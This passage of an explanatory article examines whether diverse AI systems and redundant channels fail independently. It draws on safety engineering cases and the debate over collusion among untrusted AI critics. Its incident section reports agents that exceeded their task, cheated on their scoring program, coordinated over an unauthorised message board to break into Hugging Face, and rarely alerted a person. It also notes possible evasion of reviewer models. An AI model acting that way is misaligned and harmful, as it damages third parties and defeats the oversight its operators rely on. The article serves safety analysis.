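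The more similar the critics are, the less each extra one adds. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20% chance of exposing a deception. If these chances are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But suppose instead that the same half of possible deceptions escapes every critic, and each critic has an independent 40% chance of exposing any of the others. The average critic still exposes 20%, but about 50% of deceptions escape all ten. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for programs, with difficult inputs in place of deceptions. Critics with different histories and opposing objectives might be less likely to overlook, or tolerate, the same deceptions.

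The last three conditions make coordination itself harder. Systems that cannot exchange messages have difficulty agreeing on a false story. If each system makes a single decision and keeps no memory of it, none can reward or punish another for its earlier behavior. A system that knows little about the others cannot easily predict whether they would join in.

Drexler points out that engineers already have practical reasons for many of these choices. Several competing proposals can improve an answer, critics can find mistakes, and fixed models give more stable results. If the conditions hold, adding more untrusted systems could make the overall system safer.

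### Objections and an intermediate view

Critics reply that systems much more capable than their designers may find ways to cooperate that the designers did not foresee. If all the systems would do better by cooperating, each might predict that the others will cooperate and so cooperate too, without exchanging any messages. On this view, making betrayal look attractive to each system is a weak safeguard, because the systems can also reason about the arrangement.

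Drexler answers that systems able to work this out would also realize that the group contains systems unlike themselves, including adversarial judges, and would conclude that deception is risky. This argument is persuasive only if the group is diverse. It is much weaker for copies of one model, which may reason alike and have no competing interests. Copies give the same answer to the same input, and they may support each other's answers to different inputs. Supporters of Drexler's approach suggest treating copies as a single source of information, however many there are.

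Existing language models meet some of the conditions poorly. They share much of their knowledge because they learn from much of the same public text, and their communication is hard to limit once they work over the internet. Specialised systems with less knowledge might avoid these problems, but they may perform worse than one large general model. To detect deception, critics must also be good at reasoning about deception and about other AI systems, and some researchers would prefer to build systems that never reason about these subjects.

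The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on unstated assumptions. But a developer needs to know whether a particular arrangement will work, and Drexler's argument includes no estimate of how likely that is. Experiments show that some current models can coordinate without being told to, for example by keeping prices high when they act as competing sellers, but these results cannot settle what far more capable systems would do.

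On an intermediate view, collusion is avoidable in large, carefully designed groups but becomes almost certain between two unconstrained systems as their capabilities grow. An example of the second case is a debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. A debate has the fewest possible participants, and they may be copies of the same model. They also see each other's arguments, so they can communicate through them.

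Supporters of this view also favour designs in which untrusted models only make suggestions to a conventional program. For example, when a program searches for the best schedule, a model can suggest where to look first, while the program proves which possibilities it can rule out. Bad suggestions slow the search but cannot make the program accept a wrong answer. Like Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel, this design needs a correct checker and a task that engineers can define exactly.

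## Deployed systems and the rules for certifying them

Engineers have used diverse programs in aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors for decades, mostly for tasks where the system can respond safely if the programs disagree. Many AI tasks have no such safe response, so the older systems are only a partial guide to what diversity can do for AI.

### Stopping when versions disagree

On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. If the programs disagree, the surfaces stay where they are, and the aircraft can still land. The Swedish company Ericsson used a similar design for railway interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes. Two programs work out the signal settings, and if the results differ, the trains stop.

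Neither system has to determine which program is right. Bishop compares such a pair with a vote among three versions, assuming the worst case, in which all faulty versions fail in the same way. If each version has a 10% chance of containing a fault, the vote is almost three times as likely to be unsafe as the pair. However, the pair stops whenever only one version is wrong.

In the Airbus flight-control design that Bishop describes, one computer monitors another that runs a different program. If their results differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down. Because the aircraft cannot stop in flight, another pair with a different mix of software takes over. In the Canadian CANDU reactors, two different computer systems each trigger their own shutdown mechanism, so their outputs do not need to be compared.

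Comparing programs' outputs is harder when a problem has several correct answers. If two trains approach a junction, one program may hold the first train and the other may hold the second. Either choice is safe, but the programs have to agree on one. Engineers can make the programs compare results at intermediate steps, but this limits how differently the programs can work. Reactor protection avoids the problem because either shutting down or waiting is acceptable in borderline conditions.

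This difficulty arises with language models on most open-ended tasks. Two correct summaries almost never match word for word, so a system that stopped at every difference would rarely produce anything. A looser comparison needs an adjudicator that can tell whether two texts mean the same thing, and the adjudicator is often another language model, which makes errors of its own.

Years of safe operation do not show how much the second program contributed, because a single well-made program might have been just as safe. A better measure would be how often the pair stopped because one program had made a dangerous error.

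### Backups that fail with the main system

On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, the same software fault shut down both the unit that measured the rocket's motion and its identical backup. A number became too large for the software to convert, and the two units failed within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. According to the official inquiry, the designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup would probably not share.

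Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced a number as large as the one that caused the failure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists Ariane 5 among failures that come largely from unexpected interactions between components, even when each component meets its requirements. A second team might have handled the oversized number differently. But if the requirements had left out the new rocket's flight path, both teams could have made the same wrong assumption.

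A backup also failed in the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio power company stalled. The system automatically moved the stalled software to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, University of York guidance on autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov call the lack of diversity a key factor in the blackout.

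### Separate perception channels in cars

A common argument for giving driverless cars separate perception channels rests on multiplying the channels' failure rates. Suppose one channel uses cameras, another uses radar and lidar, and each misses a hazard once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100 million encounters. Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells driving systems, has used it to promote its True Redundancy design. Part of the appeal is that testing each channel separately would take far less driving than testing the complete system.

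Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic, because some situations are hard for any channel to interpret. If even 1 in 100 of the camera channel's failures coincides with a failure of the other channel, both channels miss the same hazard once in a million encounters, a hundred times the rate the multiplication gives.

Testing the channels separately also no longer reduces the amount of testing if the company has to check whether they fail on the same hazards. To support the figure of 1 in 100 million, testers must show that the second channel fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the hazards that the camera misses. For 99% confidence, they would need to observe about 46,000 camera failures, with the second channel working every time. At one camera failure per 10,000 encounters, this takes about 460 million encounters, as many as testing the complete system directly.

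Combining the channels can itself cause failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and unknown, partly because the system switched which type of sensor it prioritized. As a result, the system never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers now use better methods of combining sensors, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

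Small trials described in the York guidance had similar problems. In a golf cart converted into a driverless taxi, a stereo camera and a lidar both measured the distance to obstacles. Two measurements cannot form a majority, so the researchers trusted the lidar and used the camera as a check. This works badly when the lidar is wrong and the camera is right, and how often that happens depends on how the two sensors' failures are correlated.

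In another trial, a network in a radio-controlled car classified the track ahead as straight or curved, then passed control to a network trained for that case. Early offline tests showed a significant improvement over a single network. However, the two driving networks, though diverse, both relied on the same classifier, which sometimes chose the wrong one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models,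 and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model running with reduced safeguards.

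Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators describe one that refused to take part and another that continued but avoided some of the more harmful actions. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that alerted a person, and at most six that considered it.

Tieman and Markou cite the incident when they warn that a population of near-identical agents "can fail as one". Their experiments used benchmark questions rather than agents, so only the details of the incident can support this reading of it.

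OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Every copy of the model inherited the results of that training, so it is a plausible common cause of misbehaviour across the copies.

However, the agents also shared their circumstances. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find the board. In a later test, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software from its coding product. Preliminary results suggest this can cut the model's tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. The model's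 behaviour therefore depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI had set for all the agents.

Communication between the agents is a third explanation. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and within six minutes a third told it to go ahead. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals among the main causes of the incident. Agents that influence each other would not fail independently even if they came from different developers.

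High participation doesn't by itself show that the agents' failures were dependent. If each agent had a 90% chance of joining in this situation, about nine in ten would join even if they had no contact with each other. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such a situation is an input with a difficulty close to 1, meaning that almost every version fails on it. A diverse group would help only if it included models that were less likely to join.

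The incident does not show whether such models were available. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but both models came from OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, so the underlying tendency is not limited to one model. But trying to cheat on a test is a much smaller step than joining a prolonged attack on another company.

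The figure of more than 90% also leaves out most of the agents that OpenAI launched, because only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands used the board. Copies of one model therefore behaved differently depending on their tasks, their reasoning budgets and what they found. The incident is good evidence that similar agents in contact are poor safeguards against each other's misconduct. To separate the effect of similarity from that of contact, researchers would need to run the same tasks with mixed groups of models, with and without communication.

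It also adds a practical condition to Drexler's argument about collusion. An agent willing to expose the others is of little use to the operators unless it has a way to report them. Any of the 1,200 agents could in principle have done so, but some of the few that considered it saw no easy way to reach a person. Refusal did work once within the group. One agent found email credentials in a system the agents had broken into and considered using them to ask a dataset's owner for access. It first asked the other agents for consent, and one of them vetoed the email.

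### One model checking another

OpenAI's coding product, Codex, includes a more formal veto. In its "auto-review" mode, a second model examines any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

The result is useful, but the agents in those records were not trying to get past that reviewer. Agents that knew about the reviewer might have disguised their actions, as many of the recorded agents tried to do to deceive the program that scored their tasks. The test also doesn't compare reviewers from different developers, so it doesn't measure what diversity would add.

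The response to the incident is a small example of different developers' models failing on different inputs. Axios reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, but their safeguards hindered the analysis. It then used GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An unnecessary refusal is a failure for a defender who needs an answer quickly. Hugging Face avoided that failure by switching to a model with different safeguards, though an attacker could benefit from the same difference.

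Wijk and colleagues had less diversity in their own investigation. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked samples by hand, but their counts of motives and refusals still depend partly on a model that might share the agents' faults.

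OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once. Before the incident, the agents' isolated environments all relied on the same internal service for software packages. This service could reach the internet, and it became a shared cause of failure for environments that were otherwise separate. OpenAI has since added two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. How much the second layer helps depends on whether one weakness could defeat both.

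### Why testing cannot establish independence at very low failure rates

Certification is hardest for systems that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about 1.1 million years between failures. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

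Independence seems to offer a way around this. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions, a rate that testers can measure. If failures are independent, a majority vote among the three fails about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the probability of failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without assuming independence, the same measurements are consistent with an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

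Testers would therefore have to verify the assumption, but this takes as long as testing the whole system. A vote among three versions fails whenever two of them fail together, so if the system's failure rate must be below one in a billion, each pair's joint failure rate must be too, and testers have to measure rates that low.

Butler and Finelli show how misleading a shorter test could be. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would estimate a coincident failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

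They argue that a more elaborate model of coincident failures would not solve the problem, because someone would have to show that it remains accurate at these low rates. Experiments cannot show that versions are independent when failures are extremely rare, although they can reveal dependence when failures are frequent enough to observe. Littlewood and Rushby's later argument about a possibly perfect channel avoids this obstacle by relying on evidence other than failure counts.

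The obstacle does not apply to most current uses of language models, which fail often enough to measure. If two models fail together on 1 in 1,000 inputs, 10,000 tests will produce about ten joint failures, so a developer can use the measured rate instead of assuming that the models fail independently. Butler and Finelli's argument applies when someone extrapolates from such tests to the failure rates required for aircraft or driverless cars.

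### What standards and the law accept

Safety standards have long allowed for common causes. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, describes a method that assigns a fraction β of a channel's failures to causes that also defeat the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5%, the pair fails about 5 times in 100,000, compared with once in a million if failures were independent. Most of these are failures shared by both channels, so improving the channels' separation helps more than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. In the 2010 edition, assessors estimate β with a checklist that covers factors such as physical separation and diversity, and the values for a pair of channels range from 0.5% to 10%.

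These values are for hardware, and applying them to trained models would be a serious mistake. In the image experiments of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, two networks that differed only in their random seeds shared about 80% of their failures, and even the most different pair tested shared about half. If half of all failures are shared (a β of 50%), adding a second channel can at most halve the number of failures.

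The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report NUREG/CR-7007 (2010) classifies the ways in which two systems can differ, including their design, manufacturer, function, measured signals, software logic and developers. It describes three broad strategies, which combine different technologies (such as analogue and digital), different approaches within one technology, or different architectures within one approach. The classification helps designers find common causes of failure that they have overlooked, but it does not measure how often two systems fail together. It also predates modern AI and has no category for overlapping training data.

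The York guidance covers learned components directly. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. They suggest varying the sensors, development tools, model architectures and training data, and having a separate team test the models. They also warn that extra components add complexity and give attackers more to target. A retrained network can improve on average but fail on inputs it used to handle correctly, so a correlation measured before retraining may no longer hold.

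Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and allows developers to achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". It does not require redundancy, and it does not mention diversity or common causes of failure. A backup that runs a copy of the same model would fit this wording, although it would make all the same mistakes as the original.

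### Learned components within defence in depth

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody understands trained models well enough to guarantee their behaviour. They therefore recommend defence in depth, in which several layers of protection surround the AI and the strongest guarantee comes from a simple, conventionally engineered layer. This approach suits an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a given area, because a conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and take over the controls, whatever the AI does.

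Driving is harder because a safety layer has to know what is on the road. If it relies on the AI's own picture of the surroundings, a pedestrian missing from that picture is invisible to both. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main weakness | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Errors in perception or decisions | None |
| AI with a conventional emergency backup | Abrupt or unnecessary interventions | Strong, for hazards that the backup can detect |
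| AI with a safety check that uses the same picture of the road | Objects missing from the shared picture | None |
| AI with a safety check that has its own AI perception | Both pictures may be wrong, or they may conflict | None |
| Diverse perception systems that build one picture, with a safety check | Errors in combining their results | Weak |
| The previous arrangement with a conventional emergency backup | Abrupt interventions, but fewer of them | Strong, for hazards that the backup can detect |

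Diverse learned components improve the last arrangement without providing its main guarantee. The model for this is a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it approaches unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. The limitation system is valuable because it reduces emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, and it can do this without being reliable enough to guarantee safety.

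A car's main AI might classify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional backup that cannot identify the object would brake hard at the last moment. A second AI system that treats every unidentified object as an obstacle could change lanes earlier, so the backup would not have to act. If the second system makes a mistake, the backup can still brake.

This use of diversity requires much weaker evidence than developers would need to show that two networks fail independently at a rate of one in a billion. They need to show only that the second system makes emergency interventions rare enough to tolerate, which they can measure in ordinary driving. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers can achieve modest confidence in diversity, and that tests can at least reveal signs that failures are not independent.

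The plan depends on the conventional backup, and it is unclear whether anyone can build an adequate one for general driving. Emergency braking responds mainly to obstacles ahead, but a US study sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association tested current automatic braking systems and found that they did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A simple backup might still be adequate, because a car can get into danger in many ways but has few emergency responses, essentially braking and swerving. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as a possible solution, provided that developers can show that the backup will always choose and carry out a suitable response.

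They also suggest several simple backups, each designed for particular conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway might need cameras that see further ahead and a system that adjusts speed. A detector would choose the backup for the current conditions. Developers would have to provide strong assurance for the detector as well, because a wrong choice could disable the protection.
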